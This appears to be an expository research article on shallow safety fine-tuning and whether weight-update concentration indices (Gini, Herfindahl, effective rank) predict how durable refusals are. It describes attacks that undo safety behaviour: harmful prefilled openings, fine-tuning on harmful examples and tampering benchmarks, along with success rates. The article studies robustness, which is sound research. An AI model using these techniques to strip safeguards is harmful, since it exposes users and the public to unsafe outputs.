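# Can concentration indices tell shallow safety fine-tuning from deep change?

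## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. A concentration index measures how unevenly a total is divided among units. Economists use such indices for incomes and market shares, and language model researchers have begun to apply related measures to the changes that fine-tuning makes inside a model. They hope to use these measures to tell whether safety training changed the model deeply or only on the surface.

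A developer might have two models that refuse harmful requests equally often. Both will be trained further before release, and the developer wants to know which model's refusals will survive. The refusal rates don't distinguish the two. One proposal is to compare each model's weights with its weights from before safety training, measure how concentrated the difference is, and trust the model whose difference is more spread out.

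*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) describes models like these. The researchers took one partly trained model with about a billion weights and made copies that differed only in the last 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. One copy finished on generic web text, another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After identical instruction training, which included examples of refusal, the two copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability. Both then went through the same ordinary preference training. Refusal fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Nothing in the earlier tests of behaviour pointed to this difference, and the question is whether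 anything in the weights would have. The copies also differed in what came before safety training, which complicates any plan to look only at what safety training changed.

### What safety training changes inside a model

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Inside the model, each token has its own list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. Researchers call these lists the residual stream, and they call the numbers the model computes along the way activations.

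Attention heads and feed-forward modules, or MLPs, write to the residual stream. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP then processes each token separately. Both work largely by multiplying activations by weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. The heads in a layer share its attention matrices, each using a slice of them. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured seven matrices per layer, four for attention and three for the MLP, for a total of 168 in a small model with 24 layers and 252 in a model with eight billion weights.

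Developers carry out safety fine-tuning in three main ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on requests paired with good answers, often refusals, to make those answers more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself and raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

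A developer often applies these in sequence, so "base model" is a relative term. It means the model just before the fine-tuning under study, and "aligned model" means the same model just after. If W is one weight matrix in the base model and W′ is the same matrix in the aligned model, the update is

ΔW = W′ − W.

Given the same incoming activation a, the outputs of the two versions of the matrix differ by exactly ΔW·a (Zhong and Raghunathan, *Watch the Weights*, 2025). In a whole model, the incoming activations differ too, because earlier layers have also changed. Some researchers therefore measure the activation shift instead, which is the difference between the two models' activations on the same input. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) fed 200 harmful requests to base and aligned models, read the residual stream at the last token of each request,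 and used the differences as the columns of a matrix.

An update and a set of activation shifts are therefore both matrices, and we can use singular values to find how many independent directions either one uses and how strong each direction is. For example, a 2×2 update with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged. The two inputs are at right angles, and so are their outputs, so the matrix has two independent directions, with singular values 3 and 1. Every matrix can be broken down this way, and the number of directions is at most the smaller of its two dimensions.

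The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, here 9 + 1 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. This total is the energy of the update. A direction's share is its squared singular value divided by that total, which is 90% for the stronger direction in the example and 10% for the weaker. A singular value measures how much the matrix stretches inputs along one direction. Researchers often interpret a large one as a sign of importance, an interpretation that *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes, but its size does not establish whether the model's refusals depend on that direction.

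### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its safety version

The idea that fine-tuning only changes a model's surface came before any attempt to measure it with an index. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a small set of examples should be enough, so they fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on only 1,000. Human judges found its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons.

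Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The resulting model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

The hypothesis has since drawn both support and criticism, partly because its terms were loose. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sorts the supporting arguments into three groups: that little data is needed, that few parameters must change, and that a small intervention at run time is enough, since a good prompt may work without any change to the weights. Critics had replied that a few examples seldom bring a model to its best performance. The paper restates the hypothesis in terms of information, as the claim that, given a pretrained model, a very short program is enough to get strong results on many hard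 tasks. In one experiment, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised a model's score on a test of school mathematics from under 30% to 72.2%.

That is good evidence for a version of the hypothesis, but it concerns how much information an adaptation needs, while a concentration index measures where the resulting change lies. An adaptation that needs little information can still change many weights. The largest training set in those experiments takes about 30 million bits and the smallest model has about three billion weights, yet training on that set could change every one of them.

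In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2026) later narrowed the earlier hypothesis to safety alone. They start from a model that can already carry out malicious requests, and so must already have the knowledge to do so. They propose that safety training teaches this model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, which they treat as an implicit binary classification task, and gives it a simple refusal mechanism with a few stock phrasings. This narrower hypothesis (SSAH) is easier to test than the original because a failure to refuse cannot come from missing knowledge.

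SSAH is probably too narrow to describe everything that safety training does. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models complied with requests more often than they produced harmful text, so some of their safe answers were not refusals. A model that gives a careful partial answer is not just picking one of two branches. Li and Kim themselves acknowledge that safety training may cause subtler changes than SSAH captures. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that finding a localised component for refusal supports the view that some refusal is modular, but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

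### Five senses of "shallow"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from papers calling safety training shallow, superficial or sparse on at least five different grounds.

- Few output tokens. Training mainly changes the opening of a response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives this for SFT and DPO under stated assumptions: the aligned model's word choices differ from the base model's near the start, and further in they stay close to it.
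- Few layers. The change, or the features that matter for safety, sit in part of the stack. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes work by Shin and Hwang, who identified such layers in a safety-trained model and transplanted them into another, which became safer without further training. The layers need not be early ones. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) the larger updates fell in the deeper layers, so a change can be shallow in this sense and deep in the stack.
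- Few weights. A small fraction of the model's numbers carries the behaviour. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, put the safety-critical share of weights at about 3% in the Llama 2 chat models.
- Few directions. The change or the behaviour lies along a handful of singular directions or activation patterns. The best-known case is the "refusal direction" of Arditi and colleagues (2024), a single direction in a model's activations whose removal, in Nakamura's summary, removes refusal.
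- Easily undone. The model behaves safely under normal conditions and stops doing so after a modest disturbance. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists further fine-tuning, reduced numerical precision and random noise among the things that can weaken safety behaviour.

A change can lie in tokens, layers, weights or directions. "Easily undone" describes how the model behaves after something has happened to it, so judging it from a single snapshot of the weights requires an argument that links the weights to that behaviour.

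Even the senses about location do not imply one another. An update that adds the same amount to every entry of a matrix changes every weight but has only one direction. If the update instead adds the same amount to each diagonal entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and leaves the rest alone, it changes one weight in a thousand but uses all 1,000 directions equally.

The size of an update is a separate property from its concentration. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found that several methods of safety fine-tuning change the MLP weights only minimally, which is sometimes taken as another sign of shallowness. A concentration index cannot detect this because it depends only on shares of the total, so halving every entry of an update leaves the index unchanged.

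### The inference in three premises

To get from an index to a forecast about which refusals will last, one needs something like the following.

1. (Few parts) A superficial change needs only a few parts of the model.
2. (High index) A change in few parts gives a high concentration index.
3. (Easily undone) A change with a high index is easily undone.

Li and Kim argue directly for Few parts. They reason that if safety training teaches a two-way choice to a model that already has every other ability, a small set of units should be enough to make that choice. Altaf describes the same expectation for weights, which is that if alignment is mostly style, it might change them only in a small, structured way.

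Whether a concentration index is high depends on what counts as a part and which matrix is measured. Once those are chosen, the rest is nearly all arithmetic. The two matrices above show that counting weights and counting directions can give opposite answers for the same update. Some measures, such as effective rank, fall as concentration rises. Wu and colleagues (2025), whose work Altaf re-examines, measured the effective rank of the full weight matrices before and after post-training. They found that it barely changed and took that as a sign that post-training is superficial.

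Wei and colleagues suggest that the sparsity of the safety-critical regions may explain why safety fails so easily, and that it could serve as a "model-intrinsic metric" of brittleness alongside testing by attack. This is very close to the proposal about the two models, but their regions are the parts of the finished model on which safe behaviour depends, while an index over ΔW counts the parts that training changed.

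Nakamura states a much weaker version of Easily undone. If nearly all of an activation shift lies in a few directions, then someone who has the base model and can edit the fine-tuned model's activations can remove nearly all of the shift by editing only those directions. This follows from the definitions. It does not extend to further fine-tuning or adversarial prompts, which Nakamura leaves out of scope. The developer with two models was worried about further training.

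Few parts and High index together imply that a superficial change produces a high index. Someone who has only the index must reason in the other direction, from a high index to a superficial change, and that inference also requires that deep changes do not produce high indices. Similarly, a fever alone does not show that a patient has influenza, because other illnesses also cause fever.

Any one of the three premises could be false while the other two are true, so each will get its own test. The tests need a precise outcome to predict, and "easily undone" is still too vague.

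## Fix the outcome: how shallow safety training shows in behaviour

Researchers have measured how shallow safety training is in behaviour in at least three ways: how far into a response the aligned model still differs from the base model, how much refusal survives further training, and how little information it takes to produce the behaviour. An index might predict one of these well and another badly, so we have to decide what counts as undoing refusals before testing whether an index predicts that they are easily undone.

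### Token depth

At every position in a response, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To compare two models at one position, researchers give both the same request and the same response so far, then compare the two sets of probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where p(v) is the aligned model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the models agree exactly. Suppose only two tokens are in play, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Step" (as in "Step 1"). If the aligned model gives them 90% and 10%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.76 with natural logarithms. If both models give 10% and 90% at some later position, the divergence there is zero. Repeating the calculation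 along the response gives a profile, and token depth is how far in the profile stays well above zero.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, computed this profile for two open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, against their chat versions. Because the chat versions seldom write harmful answers, the team had a version of GPT-3.5 without its safeguards answer 330 harmful requests, then ran both models of each pair over those answers. In both families the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar curve for the newer Llama-3.1-8B, falling from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5.

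The opening has so much influence because a base model can already continue a refusal once one has begun. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues supplied openings like these to the base models. With no supplied opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. When its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Other refusal openings worked less well, leaving rates of up to 16.4%. Training that only made a stock refusal opening more probable could therefore make a base model look almost as safe as an aligned one in an ordinary test.

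The same dependence also makes the aligned model vulnerable. When an answer began with five tokens of harmful text, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues then trained the chat model to recover from harmful openings, using 256 harmful requests. In about half of the training examples, the response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, then switched to a refusal. To preserve the rest of the model's behaviour, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers. After this training, the KL profile rose at later tokens, and the rate of harmful continuations fell to 2.8% after five harmful tokens and 4.5% after forty. The model's score for general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

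This is better evidence than the profile alone, because the researchers changed the depth of the safety training and measured the effect on robustness. Some of the gain is unsurprising, since the training included the same situation as the test. The results for attacks not covered in training are more informative. The success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for an attack that alters the request, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for one that varies how the model samples its words.

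The profile has a weakness as a measure of *safety* training. A chat model differs from its base model by everything its developer did after pretraining, and most of that has nothing to do with harmful requests. Bach and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. They counted the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did. On harmful requests the count fell from 45 at the start of the response to 35 further in, and on ordinary instructions it fell from 30 to 25. Part of the decline, then, occurs with no harmful content at all. (Their base model came from the Llama 3.1 release and their aligned model from Llama 3, so the counts also include whatever changed between releases.)

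One could summarise a profile as a single number, such as a Gini index over token positions, but that number would describe the model's outputs, so it could not replace an index over its weights.

### Why training might leave the later tokens alone

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model can therefore bring the probability of a harmful answer to zero by ruling out its first token, even if it would very likely write the rest once that token was in place. Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training data does not push the model to change more than this. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning the model is trained on its own answers, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, training almost never includes answers that begin harmfully.

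*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* turns a related idea into a proof for SFT and DPO. The argument runs as follows.

1. Assume that once a refusal or a harmful answer is under way, the base model continues it with near certainty, giving the next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small.
2. A model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. When one token already holds nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores hardly move it.
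3. The weights affect the probabilities only through the scores. The gradient of a late token's probability, which measures how much a small change in the weights would alter it, is therefore also small. It is below C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the scores.
4. SFT and DPO add up gradients from every position. The early positions contribute nearly all of the total, so the update mainly changes what the model does there.
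5. After the update the model is still confident at late positions, so the same reasoning applies to the next update. If the steps are small enough, the late positions end the training close to where they began.

The assumption in step 1 is much stronger than the paper's measurements support. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, but the paper has to argue that values around 0.5 already count as high in open-ended text. In SFT, the push on the correct token's score is one minus its probability, so it is 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1, 0.5 at probability 0.5, and 0.01 at probability 0.99. At realistic probabilities, later tokens get a weaker push, but not a negligible one. The proof also doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

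Bach and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call incomplete learning. Early tokens form part of the context for every later token, so the weights that shape them receive gradient from many terms of the training objective. A late token contributes little beyond its own term, and its signal weakens on the way back through a long context. On this account, training targets the whole response, but the signal is too weak to finish changing the later tokens. As a test, they penalised tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did during generation. Harmful continuations by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most capability scores moved by no more than a point or two. The base model's leftover preferences evidently contribute to the failure, but the test doesn't establish whether they remain because gradients fade with distance.

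The two explanations make different predictions about training a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, say fifty tokens in. The base model would give that refusal a very low probability, so the consistency argument predicts a large gradient and effective training. If position itself weakens the signal, training should work poorly there. Recovery training worked at depths of up to 100 tokens with only 256 harmful requests. This fits the consistency argument better, although the experiment was not designed to decide between the two explanations.

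After recovery training, a model's refusals still depend partly on where harmful text appears in its response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* applied a version of this training to Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested the result with 25 tokens of harmful text. The model gave harmful answers 3.8% of the time when the text came at the start of the response and 18.4% when it came partway through a refusal, so distance from the opening does not fully describe where a model's refusals hold.

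### Safety signals and changes deeper in a response

Newer models are also vulnerable to harmful openings, though some still carry clear signs of harmfulness much further into the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models with harmful openings up to thousands of tokens long. After 25 tokens, the refusal rates of several open models fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer openings, but its refusal rate fell below 25% at 100 tokens. Models with recovery training still refused around 40% of the time after 500 tokens, five times the depth at which Qi and colleagues had trained.

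Chat models use a special marker to show where the assistant's turn begins. Zhang and colleagues inserted this marker in the middle of a response and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful responses from harmless ones using the model's activations at the marker. The probe was right more than 99.5% of the time across model families. Activations at the last ordinary token of the response gave clearly worse results. Inserting the marker also led Claude Sonnet 4 to refuse more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

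The probe result alone does not refute the claim that safety training is shallow, because a model that has read much of the internet could represent the harmfulness of a text without any safety training. The return of refusals is stronger evidence against the claim, since it shows that the model can still refuse deep into a response but that ordinary generation fails to trigger the refusal. On some less thoroughly aligned models, such as a DeepSeek reasoning model, inserting the marker restored refusals less reliably, although the probe stayed close to perfect. Recognising harm is therefore separate from acting on it, and per-token KL divergence detects neither unless it changes the next word.

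Two papers from 2026 do report methods that change the output beyond the opening words. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then its reply. They compared the trained model with the same model before training, under the same instructions. The divergence between the two spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Training had moved the concentrated part of the change later in the output, but the reply itself still differed little.

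The researchers located that peak by scoring the models on text that the original model had written without any assessment or decision, but they marked the decision by where it falls in the models' own answers, so the two match only in position. Their interventions are more convincing. When they forced a decision to refuse, even the untrained model gave safe replies. When they forced a decision to comply, the trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones, so training must have changed the replies as well as the decision.

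Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report a more sustained change. They trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and rewarded them for recognising malicious intent while thinking as well as for giving a safe final answer. KL divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data, which suggests that the change is specific to safety requests. But the training also taught a new structure for the thinking, and a new structure raises KL divergence just as a new disposition does.

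Both methods use reinforcement learning, which the gradient proof does not cover, and both make the model reason about safety before it replies. Either of these features could explain the difference from the older chat models.

### Durability under further training

The developer with two equally safe models wanted to know how much of that safety would remain after more training. Token depth is relevant to that question but doesn't answer it. Qi and colleagues tested the question directly by fine-tuning the chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma on three harmless tasks and, separately, on 100 harmful examples. They repeated each run with an objective that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens of the response. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

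| Further training | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, opening protected | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, opening protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any | 1.5 | – | 1.8 | – |
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |

If refusal depends mainly on the opening, protecting the opening should protect refusal, and it did. The protected models did nearly as well on the harmless tasks as the unprotected ones, except that Llama-2 scored about four points lower in mathematics. The protection only helps where the developer controls the training, as in a commercial fine-tuning service, because someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

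The loss happens within a few updates to the weights. In a run on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2's rate was 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest source on the current state of open models. It tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, most of them further training. For each pairing of model and tampering method, the researchers searched over training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Models of seven or eight billion weights without added defences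 reached 0.86 to 0.90, and in a smaller test a 70-billion-weight Llama model reached 0.93.

Defences built into the safety training made little difference. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them, and four left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended figure on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower for a publicly released model with another of these defences, but that model's knowledge and reasoning score had dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering.

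These results are bad for open models, and they also make an index hard to test. If every model ends up near the top of the scale, the index has almost no differences left to predict. Scores vary more under milder conditions. Tuning one defence lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weakened version of one attack, but every defended model in the same comparison scored at least 0.82 against the strong version. A useful durability outcome therefore records how refusal falls as the amount of training grows, because a single worst-case score would rate nearly all these models the same.

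For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmfulness averaged 0.35 after benign fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The benign figure is pessimistic because the search kept the most harmful of the benign runs. A developer who fine-tunes once with sensible settings should expect less damage.

The score reflects both how often a model complies and how good its answers are. After tampering, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models refused about as often as their base versions but scored higher, apparently because they wrote better answers. An index meant to predict the loss of refusals should therefore be tested against the refusal rate alone, with a separate check that the model can still do useful work.

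### Description length

A third outcome ignores both the position of the change and its durability, and asks how much information the behaviour requires. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make their short-program version of the superficial alignment hypothesis exact with a measure they call task complexity:

C(T, δ | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use the weights θ.

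The smaller this number is, the more superficial the adaptation. The program can contain training examples, extra weights or a prompt, so the definition puts all of these on one scale. Standard software libraries do not count towards the number, because every real program would need them.

No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any working program that researchers find gives an upper limit. They can therefore prove that an adaptation is superficial by finding a short program, though they learn very little if the search fails. The paper reports the whole trade-off between program length and performance, without setting a threshold length below which an adaptation counts as superficial.

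In experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following with models of three to 32 billion weights, programs of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Pretrained models could perform strongly, but reaching their best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. Post-training had made existing abilities easier to use, which is a real change even if it added little knowledge.

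None of these tasks is safety, and applying the definition to safety requires deciding what the score should reward. If it counts only harmful requests that the model does not fulfil, a program could score well by starting every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The program needs only those 25 characters, or 200 bits at eight bits each, and a few lines of code. On the figures of Qi and colleagues, it would reduce the Llama-2 base model's harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. It would also refuse a request for a soup recipe. To be informative about safety training, the score has to reward helpful answers to harmless requests as well.

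One could also reverse the definition and measure fragility as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that removes an aligned model's refusals. If a short program were enough for nearly every model, as a small effort is with tampering, this measure would have the same ceiling problem.

### How one model can look both shallow and deep

After recovery training, Llama-2-7B-Chat has a raised KL profile well into the response and refuses after most harmful openings, so its safety training is deeper when measured by token depth. Qi and colleagues found that it also kept more of its refusals after harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its safety behaviour, though in several cases less completely than before. The model had learned how to continue after a harmful opening, but recovery training did not prevent later training from changing that behaviour.

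The Gemma and Llama-2 chat models show the same early peak in divergence, so they fall in the same class by token depth. But training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers to 23.4% in Llama-2 and left it at 2.0% in Gemma. The early peak therefore does not reveal whatever protected Gemma.

Description length can also contradict token depth, because a change can be superficial by the number of bits but deep by the number of tokens. The instructions in *SHALLOWDEFEND* that make a model assess, decide and reply are under 500 characters long, or under 4,000 bits. When Ma and colleagues gave them to Qwen3-8B without any training, the share of safe replies in multi-turn attacks rose from 46.1% to 71.8%. The instructions changed the model's word choices from the first position to the end of the response.

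These outcomes conflict because they measure different things. Token depth compares two existing models on a fixed text. Durability depends on weights that don't exist yet, so it varies with the data, amount of training and settings that someone will choose later. Description length measures the least information needed to produce a behaviour, and that method may differ greatly from the one the developer used. For the developer with two models, the outcome to fix is the fall in refusal rate after a stated amount of the further training that both will actually undergo, with the rate recorded at several points along the way.

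## Choose an index: what Gini, Herfindahl and effective rank count

To predict the outcome, the developer with two models needs a number that describes each model's update. Nearly all the indices in this literature start by dividing the update into N units, such as layers, weights or directions, and computing pᵢ, unit i's share of the total energy. The result depends heavily on how one chooses the units, but for now we take them as given.

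Which of two updates is more concentrated can depend on the index. Consider two made-up updates with ten units each. In update A, one unit accounts for 0.46 of the total change and the other nine for 0.06 each. In update B, five units account for 0.2 each and the other five did not change. Update B is more concentrated by the Gini index (0.50 versus 0.36), but update A is more concentrated by the Herfindahl index (0.244 versus 0.200).

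### Indices over a list of shares

The simplest index is the top-k share, the combined share of the k largest units, but even its ranking of A and B depends on k. With k = 1, A is more concentrated, at 46% against 20%. With k = 3, B is slightly more concentrated, at 60% against 58%, and with k = 5 it is far more concentrated, at 100% against 70%.

A Lorenz curve uses every k at once. Sort the units from smallest to largest, then plot the combined share of the smallest 10% of units, the smallest 20%, and so on. If all units are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal, and the more uneven they are, the further it sags below. The Gini index is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve:

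G = (1/N) · Σ (2i − N − 1) · p₍ᵢ₎,

where p₍₁₎ is the smallest share and p₍N₎ the largest. Each share is multiplied by a number that depends only on its rank. With ten units, these numbers run from −9 for the smallest to 9 for the largest in steps of two. In A, the multipliers of the nine small units add up to −9, so G = (9 × 0.46 − 9 × 0.06)/10 = 0.36. In B, only the top five units count, and G = (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9) × 0.2/10 = 0.50. When k units out of N hold equal shares and the rest hold nothing, G is 1 − k/N, so it can never quite reach 1.

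The Herfindahl index squares the shares instead of ranking them:

HHI = Σ pᵢ².

The Herfindahl index (HHI), the sum of squared shares, is 0.46² + 9 × 0.06² = 0.244 for A and 5 × 0.2² = 0.200 for B. Its inverse is the effective number of units, which is 4.1 for A and 5 for B. A is therefore the more concentrated update by HHI, although B is more concentrated by Gini.

The quantity 1 − Σ pᵢ², often called the Gini–Simpson index, is easy to confuse with the Gini coefficient. Österreicher and Casquilho note in *On the Gini–Simpson Index and Its Generalisation* that researchers in different fields have reinvented it several times. It equals 1 − HHI, so it rises as concentration falls, and unlike the Gini coefficient, it isn't based on the Lorenz curve. "Gini" in a paper about a model's weights could refer to either one, and the formula shows which.

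Shannon entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where a unit with no share adds nothing. Its exponential, exp(H), is another effective number, equal to N when all units are equal and to 1 when one unit holds everything. It is 6.5 for A and 5 for B, so B is more concentrated by this measure, as it is by Gini.

The Hoyer measure comes from signal processing. For a list of non-negative amounts c₁, …, c_N, it is

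Hoyer = (√N − Σcᵢ / √Σcᵢ²) / (√N − 1).

If the amounts are shares, they sum to 1 and the fraction in the numerator is 1/√HHI. Hoyer is then HHI rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so for a fixed number of units it ranks updates in the same order as HHI. Hoyer is 0.53 for A and 0.43 for B.

### When the indices must agree

Gini, HHI and sign-reversed entropy can disagree like this only when neither list majorizes the other. One list majorizes another if their totals are equal and, for every k, its k largest entries add up to at least as much as the other's. Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, gives this definition and the matching requirement on an index, strict Schur-convexity, which all three indices meet. It requires the index to be higher for the majorizing list unless the two lists are reorderings of each other. On a Lorenz diagram with the same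 number of units, majorization means that the majorizing list's curve never rises above the other's.

These three indices can therefore disagree only when the Lorenz curves cross, as those of A and B do just after the seventh unit. The smallest five units hold 30% of the energy in A and none in B, while the smallest nine hold 54% in A and 80% in B. B's five empty units raise its Gini substantially because they fill the bottom half of the ranking, but they add nothing to its HHI. A's one large unit supplies 87% of A's HHI.

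These indices all give the same ranking unless the two curves cross, which a developer can check by plotting them. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the index, so a developer who chooses the index after seeing the results can also choose the ranking.

### Counting directions

Researchers who study updates usually take singular directions as their units, so pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ², where σᵢ is the i-th largest singular value of ΔW. Altaf compared five ways to calculate a number of directions from the singular values. The table gives each formula and its values for A and B, treating their ten units as directions.

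| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01·σ₁ | 10 | 5 |
| 90% energy rank | fewest directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 9 | 5 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 9.3 | 5 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σpᵢ² | 4.1 | 5 |
| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 2.2 | 5 |

All five measures fall as concentration rises, whereas Gini and HHI rise. The five agree about B because its active directions are all equal. For A they range from 2.2 to 10, and A looks more diffuse than B on some measures and more concentrated on others.

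Real updates behave like A. Altaf fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights on 10,000 instruction examples and expressed each measure as a fraction of the largest possible rank. The update used 97% of the available directions by the threshold count, 38% by the participation ratio and 10% by the stable rank. None of these figures is wrong. The update had a few strong directions and a very long tail of weak ones, and the measures give the tail different weights. (Each measure also has a characteristic value on pure noise, without which the raw percentages are hard to interpret.)

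Three of the five belong to a single family, or nearly so. The Rényi effective number of order α is

R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

At order 0 every nonzero share contributes 1, so R₀ counts the nonzero directions, and the threshold count is a practical version of it. The formula approaches exp(H) as α approaches 1 and equals the participation ratio at order 2. As α grows without limit, only the largest share matters, which gives the stable rank. For A, the values at orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity are 10, 6.5, 4.1 and 2.2. B's value is 5 at every order, and A's falls below it at an order of about 1.5.

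Ecologists call the members of this family Hill numbers and have used them for decades to measure the effective number of species in a habitat. For any matrix, R_α either falls or stays the same as α rises. As Altaf points out, an update's stable rank being below its participation ratio is therefore not a discovery about that update.

The entropy effective rank differs from the order-1 member of the family because it uses the singular values themselves instead of their squares. Roy and Vetterli introduced it in *The Effective Rank* as a continuous version of the ordinary rank of a matrix. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, equals that rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal, and does not change when the matrix is rescaled or rotated. Leaving the singular values unsquared makes the list more even, which is why A scores 9.3 here and 6.5 at order 1. Similarly, A's Gini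 index drops from 0.36 to 0.14 when computed on singular values instead of energies, while B's stays at 0.50. A reported index is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies whether it was computed on singular values or energies.

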